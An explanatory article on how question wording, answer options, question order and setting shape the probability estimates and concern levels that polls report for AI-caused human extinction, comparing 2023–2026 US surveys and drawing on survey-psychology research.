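# How question wording and setting shape the public's probability estimates of AI catastrophe

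## What happens when someone is asked for a probability

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) now often ask the public about the worst case, usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many surveys merge the two. Respondents give a probability judgment, which is their stated chance that an event will happen, as a number or as a likelihood word such as "unlikely". These judgments differ a great deal between surveys, partly because of the elicitation. This is the whole procedure for obtaining a judgment: the wording, the answer format, the order of the questions, the setting and the person asking. Survey psychologists learned most of what they know about elicitation from other subjects, such as abortion, inflation and foreign policy, and researchers have repeated only some of that work with questions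 about AI.

Suppose a speaker spends forty minutes of a livestream explaining how AI systems might slip out of human control, then asks viewers to type in the chat the chance that AI ends badly. Four hundred viewers respond, with answers such as 50, 30, 90, 50, 99 and 10. The next day, a post announces that people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 54%. Those who follow the subject would call this the audience's p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, usually with no fixed event or date. This example is invented, but such shows exist, including one hosted by Liron Shapira that takes questions from a YouTube chat. Announcing a talk to a journalist's weekly symposium, Shapira asked in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, "Will her sharp, skeptical audience agree that P(Doom) is high?"

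Live events include talks as well as livestreams. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk, where about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Before the talk, 129 of them answered an anonymous poll. A national poll tries to reach a cross-section of a country's adults, as AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) did with 1,036 Americans. An online panel survey draws on people who have signed up to answer questionnaires on the web, often with quotas for age, sex and region. National polls can also run online, but they recruit people differently. For example, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey that used an online panel whose organisers selected members by chance rather than relying on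 volunteers.

Anyone who tells the public about a risk and asks what it thinks is a risk communicator, whether they are a pollster, academic, journalist or campaigner. Some people have more than one of these roles. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was both the speaker at Harvard and a co-author of the survey. According to its *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polls voters and also educates policymakers and the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They showed 1,063 Americans in an online panel 18 messages about AI, four at a time, to find out which would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about existential risk came last. Campaigners can run sound surveys, and this one reported a result that probably disappointed some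 in the campaign. But when several wordings are defensible, a campaigner has a reason to prefer the one that helps their movement.

### Four steps to an answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and reports it. The paper is about attitude questions, which ask whether someone favours or opposes something. Applying its model to probabilities is therefore a small extrapolation, but each step has an obvious counterpart in the chat.

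A viewer must first understand the question, and "ends badly" could mean extinction, mass unemployment or a surveillance state, by 2030 or ever. When the wording leaves this open, people infer the meaning from whatever came just before. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a measure before Congress on which most had no opinion. Right after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents had apparently taken it for an anti-inflation measure. Support did not rise when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire (8.8% in favour), and in a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect. Forty minutes on runaway AI would probably influence a viewer's answer in a similar way, because "ends badly" doesn't specify an outcome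 or a date.

The next step is recall. Few viewers already have a probability in mind, so they search their memory and retrieve only a sample of their beliefs. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that this sample over-represents the most accessible beliefs, which may be accessible only because they are recent, often repeated or prominent in the situation. People who know and care little about an issue may retrieve almost nothing relevant and rely on the credibility or attractiveness of the source. Survey respondents rarely have the time or motivation to search more thoroughly, and viewers answering in a chat that scrolls past in seconds have even less time. They are more likely to recall the speaker's arguments, which they have just heard, than counter-arguments they read months ago.

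The viewer must then weigh these beliefs and combine them into a judgment, perhaps by rough averaging. The result depends on the standard of comparison the viewer has in mind. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, describes a Cold War example. When asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it, 36% of Americans said yes, but 73% said yes when the question followed one about letting American reporters into a Communist country. The earlier question gave them no new information about reporters, but it brought to mind a norm of even-handedness. On the stream, a remark about the odds of nuclear war or the speaker's own p(doom) could serve as that standard. Viewers may need one more than the Cold War respondents did, because there is no natural way to convert a film scene, a scientist's warning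 and a chatbot's blunder into a percentage.

In the last step, the viewer reports the judgment, fitting it to the answer format and perhaps editing it to match earlier answers or to look respectable. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", so a person who thought the probability was 4% and a person who thought it was one in a million gave the same answer. The chat accepts any number, but viewers type it beneath everyone else's, so they may conform by moving their answers towards the ones they see. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found the four-step model still productive after thirty years, but thought it neglected social pressures and lack of motivation, both of which are common in a livestream.

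Survey answers still have to be summarized and described, and this can be done in different ways. Kestin and Soares note that when researchers put nearly the same question to AI specialists in 2023, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave high figures. Someone posting about the survey could call either number "the average". Descriptions of what respondents think can also differ. On 16 September 2026, two outlets covered what was apparently the same poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a perception of risk, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports an emotion, and a person can have one without the other.

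### Three ways for the number to be wrong

The claim that people put the chance at 54% may be wrong, partly because the 400 viewers don't represent the public well. They chose to watch a programme about AI risk and then chose to type an answer.

The average of 400 viewers' answers can also be off by chance, since another 400 from the same audience would have given a slightly different average. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and viewers answer independently, the average of 400 answers has a standard error of 30/√400 = 1.5 points, and 95% of such averages would fall within about 3 points of the mean for the whole audience. Four times as many viewers would halve that margin.

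Averaging can also fail because the way the question is asked pushes everyone's answer in the same direction. If the speaker had asked about extinction by a stated date, before the talk and on a private form, the same 400 people might have averaged 25%. More viewers would not correct this kind of error or a lopsided sample. Even a million typed answers would only give a more precise estimate of how this kind of audience answers this kind of question.

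In "The total survey error framework", a section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik distinguishes random from systematic error by imagining one survey run 1,000 times. The spread of the results is the variance, or random error, and the gap between their mean and the true value is the bias, or systematic error. Bias can come from the choice of respondents or from the questions, and getting one right does not make up for getting the other wrong: "Perfect sampling with bad survey questions will produce bad estimates".

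Published margins of error cover only part of the error in a survey. The AP-NORC margin of 4.1 points reflects the chance variation from sampling 1,036 adults, and it would be no wider if the questions had been badly worded. Groves and Lyberg (2010) observe in *Total survey error* that measuring the other components of error often requires designs so burdensome that most surveys never do it.

Probability judgments are harder to survey than people's heights because some respondents may have no settled view to report, let alone a considered belief, meaning one that is stable, coherent, responsive to reasons and connected to what the person does. If so, the question partly creates the opinion that the pollster reports.

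### Splitting the sample

Researchers can use a split-sample experiment to test whether a question's wording affects answers. They give randomly chosen halves of the respondents different versions of the question, so that a difference in answers is due to the version. In an early experiment by Donald Rugg, described by CBS News, half the sample said whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and half said whether it should "forbid" them. The choice between these verbs still affected answers in the 1970s, when between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech but only about 22% would "forbid" it, according to Druckman.

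In an invented example, a survey randomly assigns 1,000 people to two groups of about 500. One group answers three questions about AI accidents before estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The other group answers the same questions but gives the estimate first. In the group asked about accidents first, 44% put the chance at 20% or higher, compared with 32% in the other group. Because assignment was random, any differences between the groups in age, politics, existing worry or anything else beforehand are due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 6 points in either direction with groups this size. The 12-point gap is too large for that, so the order of the questions caused at least some of it. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 13 points, and chance alone could explain the same gap.

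Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a real effect of about the same size from December 2008. In that survey, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked straight after a question on President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when that question did not come first. Experiments can also have more than two arms. In Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'*, respondents were randomly assigned to read that 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people had voted illegally in an election with a million voters. Of those who read about one illegal vote, 41% called it a "major problem", compared with 69% of those who read about 10,000. Because the assignment was random, Pew could attribute the difference to the number.

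The method works even on an unrepresentative sample. If all 1,000 respondents were fans of the livestream, the order of the questions would still have caused the gap among them, though the gap might be larger or smaller among other people. The experiment doesn't show which half gave the better answer, so some pollsters split the sample just as a precaution. AP-NORC, for example, showed half its respondents the answer options in reverse order. Pew Research Center explains that in its own surveys, this approach spreads the effect of order evenly but doesn't remove it.

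Comparing two separate polls gives much weaker evidence about the effect of wording. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll covered by Android Central, 53% of Americans called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The wording may well explain part of the 26-point gap, but so may the dates, the pollsters' methods, the answer options and the first poll's restriction to registered voters. The two totals alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

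Borrowing another survey's question does not solve the problem either. Kestin and Soares adapted theirs from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but their audience's median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. They list several likely reasons for the gap. Their audience was self-selected and came from a different population. Its members were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of giving any number. AI had also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys. Giving two versions of the question to halves of the same audience would isolate the effect of the added assumption or of the ranges, but not of self-selection or the passage of time.

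Comparisons between separate polls are more informative when the pollster repeats the same wording in a similar place in the questionnaire, which is Pew Research Center's rule for tracking opinion over time. Even then, Pew's move from telephone interviews to an online panel disrupted some of its trends.

### What framing covers

All these influences are usually called framing, a word with many meanings (Druckman quotes seven definitions). For probability judgments about AI, it is useful to define framing broadly, to include the wording of the question, any numbers supplied with it, the answer format, the order of the questions, and the audience in front of which a person answers.

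The most famous framing experiment tested a much narrower kind of framing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each would save 200 on average, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman calls this equivalency framing, because the two descriptions are logically the same and differ only in whether they present the outcomes as gains or losses. Emphasis framing instead draws attention to a different consideration, as the question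 about American reporters did.

How to interpret a shift in people's estimates depends on its cause. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of extinction in one question and a 90% chance of survival in another has made a mistake, since the two must add up to 100%. But someone whose estimate rises after three questions on AI accidents may have remembered something relevant, and Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Sometimes the wording changes the event itself. In a Pew Research Center experiment, 60% of Americans said that plenty of "jobs" were available locally and 48% said that plenty of "good jobs" were, which is not irrational. "AI ends badly" and "AI causes human extinction" are also different events, and a careful person should give the first a higher probability.

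## Concern, likelihood words and probabilities in national polls

In the year to September 2026, pollsters reported that 45%, 53%, 63% and 73% of Americans saw AI as some kind of danger to humanity's survival. The pollsters had asked different questions, so the gaps don't necessarily reflect disagreement or rapid change in opinion. Some asked about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Others asked people to choose a likelihood word, such as "somewhat likely", or to grade a risk as "moderate" or "significant". None of the figures came from a question that asked for a numerical probability.

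Headline writers often treat concern, likelihood words and probabilities as interchangeable. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported that "most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day", although most of the people counted had chosen only "somewhat likely". International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) counted people who were "somewhat concerned" as afraid. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) made a stronger claim, based on a poll in which the largest group of worried respondents had called the risk moderate.

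### What the pollsters asked

The 53% comes from a survey that YouGov (2025) ran for Yahoo, and the 45% from YouGov (2026), which repeated a question about concern that it has asked for several years. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a late-2024 result that appears to belong to the same series. The 63% comes from a poll that Public First ran for Politico and that The Express Tribune also covered. The 73% is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two other polls came out in September 2026: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a survey for The Economist.

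In the table's question column, the words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey reported by MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024; 1,110 US adults | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025; 1,112 US adult citizens | Concern about AI causing the end of the human race | 16% very, 27% somewhat (43% in all) |
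| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | "How likely do you think it is" that this prediction "will come true at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity" | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely, 14% not likely at all (53% likely in all, after rounding) |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned respondents are about a "possibility": that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all, 18% not sure |
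| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune and Landymore | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September 2026; Americans | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
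| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

The same poll can produce several accurate headline totals, depending on which answer categories are counted. Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate"; without them, the total would be 37%. Counting only the top category gives 20% in the Yahoo poll, 18% in YouGov's April survey and 38% in Quinnipiac's.

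The answer options also matter. The Yahoo question had no "not sure" option, and 53% of respondents called the destruction of humanity likely while 47% called it unlikely. When YouGov offered "not sure" in April 2026, 18% chose it, the same share as said they were very concerned. Some Yahoo respondents were probably also unsure but had to pick a side.

### Why a small chance can be a large concern

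A person who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 3% can truthfully report being very concerned without expecting it to happen. Few people would board an airliner with a 3% chance of crashing, even though it would very probably land safely. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance of everyone dying amounts to 240 million deaths on average, so concern is a sensible response.

Quinnipiac's wording makes concern especially easy to report. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival, and anyone who can't rule that out has some grounds for concern, even if they don't think it probable. YouGov's question is more demanding because it names an outcome that AI "will cause", though it too is about the "possibility".

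The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may report how much they worry, given how likely they think the outcome is, while others may report how much it would matter if it happened. On the second reading, almost everyone should be very concerned about the end of the human race. In April 2026, only 18% said they were, so most respondents probably did take probability into account, but the answers don't show how much weight they gave it.

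Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% may also answer "not very concerned", because they feel resigned or have decided not to think about it. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and they ranked the causes somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern.

Another pair of YouGov results suggests that concern doesn't follow the rules of probability closely. In a survey on technology in general, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. When a question named AI, the figure was 45%. AI is a technology, so the first outcome must be at least as probable as the second. The 4-point difference is small enough to be chance, but a measure that tracked probability should have been higher for the broader category, which also includes nuclear and biological weapons.

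Even careful writers can report concern as belief. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites Quinnipiac's figures and concludes that 73% "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Concerned people presumably think the chance is above zero, but many of the 25% who were unconcerned may think so too. The 73% figure could therefore be too low if "a risk" means any chance at all, or far too high if it means a substantial chance.

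### What people mean by "likely"

People attach very different numbers to likelihood words, even though these words look closer to probabilities than statements of concern do. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues agreed on a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the others what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

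Members of the public also vary in how they interpret likelihood words. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probability the phrase conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. Their average answer was well below 90%, even when they could consult the panel's definitions.

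The probability people attach to a word also depends on the event it describes. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986) that people read the same word as a higher probability when it described something common. "Somewhat likely" may therefore mean 60% for rain and much less for extinction. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments was about AI. They also asked people to turn words into numbers, whereas a poll respondent chooses a word for a vague sense of the odds.

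Poll respondents seem to use "likely" loosely. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. These shares add up to 237%, so the average American called more than two of the five at least somewhat likely. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so if the causes are separate, at most one of them can have a chance above 50%. Many respondents must therefore have meant something weaker than "more likely than not". Some may have been judging what an alien invasion would do if one came.

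The Yahoo survey has a similar puzzle in its five predictions, the last of which was "AI will destroy humanity". The first was that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 61% called this likely. The fourth was that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it, and 63% called that likely. Since the two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely, although the two are very hard to reconcile. Perhaps these respondents took "likely" to mean "could well happen", or perhaps they judged each item without looking back at the others. Either way, some of the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely may not put its chance above half.

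"Risk" can also refer to both the chance of a harm and its severity. In the Politico poll, "almost certain" can only describe a probability, but a "moderate" risk could be a middling chance of catastrophe or a small chance that respondents rate higher because the harm would be so severe. Respondents could therefore judge probability at the top of the scale and a mixture of probability and severity further down.

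### One respondent in six polls

These effects are easiest to see in a person whose belief never changes. Suppose a respondent, Maria, thought in October 2025 that there was a 3% chance of AI destroying humanity, and still thought so at the end of September 2026. She takes the prospect seriously, uses words in their ordinary senses and answers every question honestly.

| Poll | Maria's answer | Does the headline count her as alarmed? |
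|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | "Not likely at all" or "not very likely" | No |
| YouGov's repeated question | "Somewhat concerned" | Yes |
| Public First for Politico | Moderate, or very small | Only if she grades risk partly by severity |
| CBS News | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | Yes |
| YouGov for The Economist | The risks are "very serious" | Yes |
| Quinnipiac | "Somewhat concerned" or "very concerned" | Yes |

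Maria counts as alarmed in four of the polls, as unalarmed in one, and as either in the Politico poll. Her answer to CBS News doesn't depend on her 3% estimate, because she may think an AI model is quite likely to harm some people without threatening everyone. If a pollster asked for a number, she would say 3%, and a journalist could report that she thinks humanity has a 97% chance of surviving AI.

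If every American were like Maria, the Yahoo poll would find that nobody thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, while the Quinnipiac poll would find that everyone is concerned about a threat to human survival. Newspapers could report the difference as a dramatic change in public opinion, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The example is deliberately extreme, and real respondents differ in what they believe as well as in how they use words. The reverse can also happen, since a fatalist who puts the chance at 60% but doesn't dwell on it would be among the 53% in the Yahoo poll and among the 25% in Quinnipiac's who were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Converting either total into the other would require knowing how many such people there are.

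### Did the news change people's minds?

Some of the differences between the polls may also reflect real changes of opinion, because the polls span an eventful year. In September 2026 alone, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it. In the same month, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

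Public First began polling within days of the resignation, when people had reason to revise their views. Many seem to have trusted the AI leaders who warn of such dangers. The Express Tribune reports that about half of the respondents thought these leaders genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. On 22 September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) described the public as more worried than ever.

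YouGov's repeated question gives better evidence that opinion does change. In 2023, when respondents considered AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, 46% were concerned about it. The figure was 36% in late 2024 and 37% in March 2025, then 43% that June and 45% in April 2026. The rise between March and June 2025 is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance with two samples of this size. The longer rise from 36% to 45% is clearer and probably reflects a real change, since the wording seems to have stayed the same, but it came before the September news.

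YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which appeared by mid-September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A quirk in the question's wording would probably have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why concern rose only among liberals.

Answers to other questions hardly changed. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. These surveys all came before September, but a comparison from Quinnipiac University Poll includes that month. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily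 lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In the poll published on 30 September, the figures were 53% and 34%. If the month's news frightened people, it did not make them more pessimistic about AI in their own lives, though they may still have become more worried about extinction.

The largest gap between two questions about concern is 28 points, between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September. Part of it comes from the "not sure" option. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, a gap of about 20 points. News between the two surveys, the wording ("will cause the end of the human race" versus "could potentially threaten human survival") and the setting (online versus a phone interview) may each explain some of the remaining gap.

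News is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In YouGov's series, the largest difference between any two of these readings was 10 points. Even liberals, at 61%, were less concerned under YouGov's wording than the whole public was under Quinnipiac's. News also cannot explain why Politico's total would fall from 63% to 37% with a different cut-off, because those figures describe the same people on the same days. Still, some of the difference between an October 2025 poll and a September 2026 one may come from timing rather than wording.

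### Where the surveys agree

Roser compared five recent surveys of American adults, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. This is good evidence that the effects of question wording don't make polls worthless as a guide to what people feel about AI.

All five surveys Roser included recruited respondents at random, by phone or through panels. He left out polls that use volunteer panels, including YouGov's. As a warning about such panels, he cites a poll in which one in five young Americans, those aged under 30, agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew later put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and the figure was 3%.

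Wording did affect the size of each group. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March question asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good. The negative shares were nearly the same, at 52% in Pew's survey and 55% in Quinnipiac's. Negative views therefore outnumbered positive ones in both surveys, but by almost six to one in Pew's and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The two questions also asked about different things, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference.

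Four of the five surveys took place between March and July 2026, so September's news did not cause the negative majority. Strong opinions in the Ipsos survey were also mostly negative, with 17% of Americans calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good".

This agreement supports the claim that more Americans lean against AI than towards it, but it is very little evidence of what chance they give to an existential catastrophe. Worries about jobs, privacy and fake videos could produce all five results even if every American put that chance at 1%, and the same results would be quite possible if they all put it at 15%. Because the results fit both cases about equally well, they can't show which is closer to the truth, and neither could more surveys of the same kind.

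In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, a smaller share than for any of the 15 other harms listed. By comparison, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. The lowest share among the other harms was 37%, for the reinforcement of societal biases.

People can feel positive about AI in general and still worry that it could end humanity. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. The two surveys were two years apart and defined frequent use differently, but they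 suggest that many people hold both views. A poll that recorded only whether people felt positive or negative about AI would miss this, and it would not distinguish someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% from someone who puts it at 15%. The June 2026 poll by The Argument did ask about extinction, but again recorded answers in words rather than numbers.

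## Vaguely defined events

Asking for a number would remove the ambiguity of "likely", but respondents might still be estimating the chances of different events. To prevent this, a question must specify the outcome, the deadline, which causes count and what conditions to assume, and the phrase "AI catastrophe" doesn't specify any of them.

The deadline matters because risk accumulates. Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a constant 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Over n years, the total chance is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% over ten years, 5% over 50, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The Yahoo survey asked whether AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future", so this respondent could honestly have answered "somewhat likely" while thinking the danger in their own lifetime is small.

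The conditions a question sets can matter just as much. Suppose a man puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if AI companies carry on as they like and 5% if governments step in, and thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will. His overall estimate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The question at the Harvard talk told people to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, so his answer there should be 30%.

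### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, check whether a question is too vague by asking if a clairvoyant who knew the whole future could answer it without requesting clarification. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) call this the clairvoyance test in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, and others call it the clarity test.

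The manual, a guide for interviewers eliciting estimates from experts, gives the "price of wheat in 1980" as an example that fails the test. The clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the interviewer meant the buying or the selling price. The manual improves this to the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. The test is harder to pass than it looks, because even this version doesn't specify the kind of wheat.

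In later versions of the test, the clairvoyant knows every fact but has no judgment, and so can count deaths but can't decide whether an outcome is bad. "AI goes badly" therefore fails the test. Suppose the clairvoyant sees a 2060 in which AI has cured most cancers, eliminated half of all office jobs and helped terrorists kill a million people. Two people who were certain of every detail of that future could still disagree about whether AI had gone badly, in which case one would put the probability at 100% and the other at 0%.

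"AI destroys humanity" is also vague, though it sounds much more definite. Suppose that in 2075, AI-controlled weapons acting on human orders kill 99% of the world's people, and the survivors rebuild. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether humanity counts as destroyed, and whether AI or the people who gave the orders destroyed it. The phrase also has no deadline.

The AI researchers' survey that Kestin and Soares adapted asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction is a clear outcome, but disempowerment is less clear. AI systems might one day run every government and company while people lead long, comfortable lives with no say in anything. Some respondents would call that severe disempowerment, and others a success. A clairvoyant could tell whether the disempowerment was permanent, but nobody else could ever confirm it.

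Joining the two outcomes with "or" also makes answers easy to misreport. A respondent who gives extinction a 3% chance and a lesser but permanent loss of control a 15% chance should answer 18%. A headline writer could report that as an 18% chance of extinction, six times the respondent's estimate.

The cause is probably the hardest part of an AI catastrophe to define. If a pollster asked whether any human will be alive on 1 January 2101, a clairvoyant could answer by looking. But saying that AI caused an extinction means that it would not have happened without AI, and a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen still doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. A pollster can reduce the ambiguity with rules, such as counting a virus if an AI system designed it, but no survey question could cover every case.

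### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

People often interpret a vaguely defined event in different ways without noticing, even when the question is about the weather. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) paid 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to explain what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain will fall on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. The respondents chose between this reading and two others, that it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region.

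About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The Europeans also tended to pick the correct reading as the worst of the three. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

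On the meteorologists' reading, it may not rain at all tomorrow, whereas on the other two it certainly will, and only the time or place is uncertain. Most people could restate the number correctly, as "3 in 10" or as odds of 7 to 3 against, but they didn't understand which event it referred to.

Long exposure to percentage forecasts of rain did little to help people understand them. New Yorkers, who had heard them since 1965, did best, but people in Amsterdam had heard them since 1975 and still mostly misread them. The share of a person's life spent with such forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing the correct reading. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) reported that many people still took a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. By analogy, years of talk about p(doom)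 may not lead people to agree on what the term means.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors also describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The rain and Prozac examples concern other topics, but they suggest that some people may take "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" to mean that a tenth of the population would die, or that one expert in ten expects a catastrophe.

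Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to, such as days like today or patients on the drug. This is little help with extinction, because there is only one future and no set of similar planets to count. A young woman in Athens had the right idea about a 30% chance of rain when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow. For a one-off event, the pollster can only describe the event as clearly as possible.

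### New words and new deadlines

Researchers have tested how changing the wording of catastrophe questions affects people's answers. Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to what people believe about AI now, but they are still useful evidence about the effects of wording.

In July 2018, 395 Americans in an online study estimated how likely humanity was to "go extinct" or to "be wiped out" from any cause. The two phrases describe nearly the same event, and the choice between them made no significant difference. But if about half the respondents saw each phrase, the study could easily have missed a gap of 3 percentage points in the average 50-year estimate (only 8%) or 6 points in the average 500-year estimate (29%).

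Respondents gave higher estimates for longer periods, with medians of 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. These figures are roughly consistent with one another. A 5% risk in every century would compound to 23% over five centuries, close to the 20% they gave. The 1% and 5% estimates imply that the second half of the coming century is about four times as dangerous as the first, which is possible. However, each person answered for all three periods and may have adjusted the later answers to fit the earlier ones. Asking a separate group about each period would have been a stricter test of consistency.

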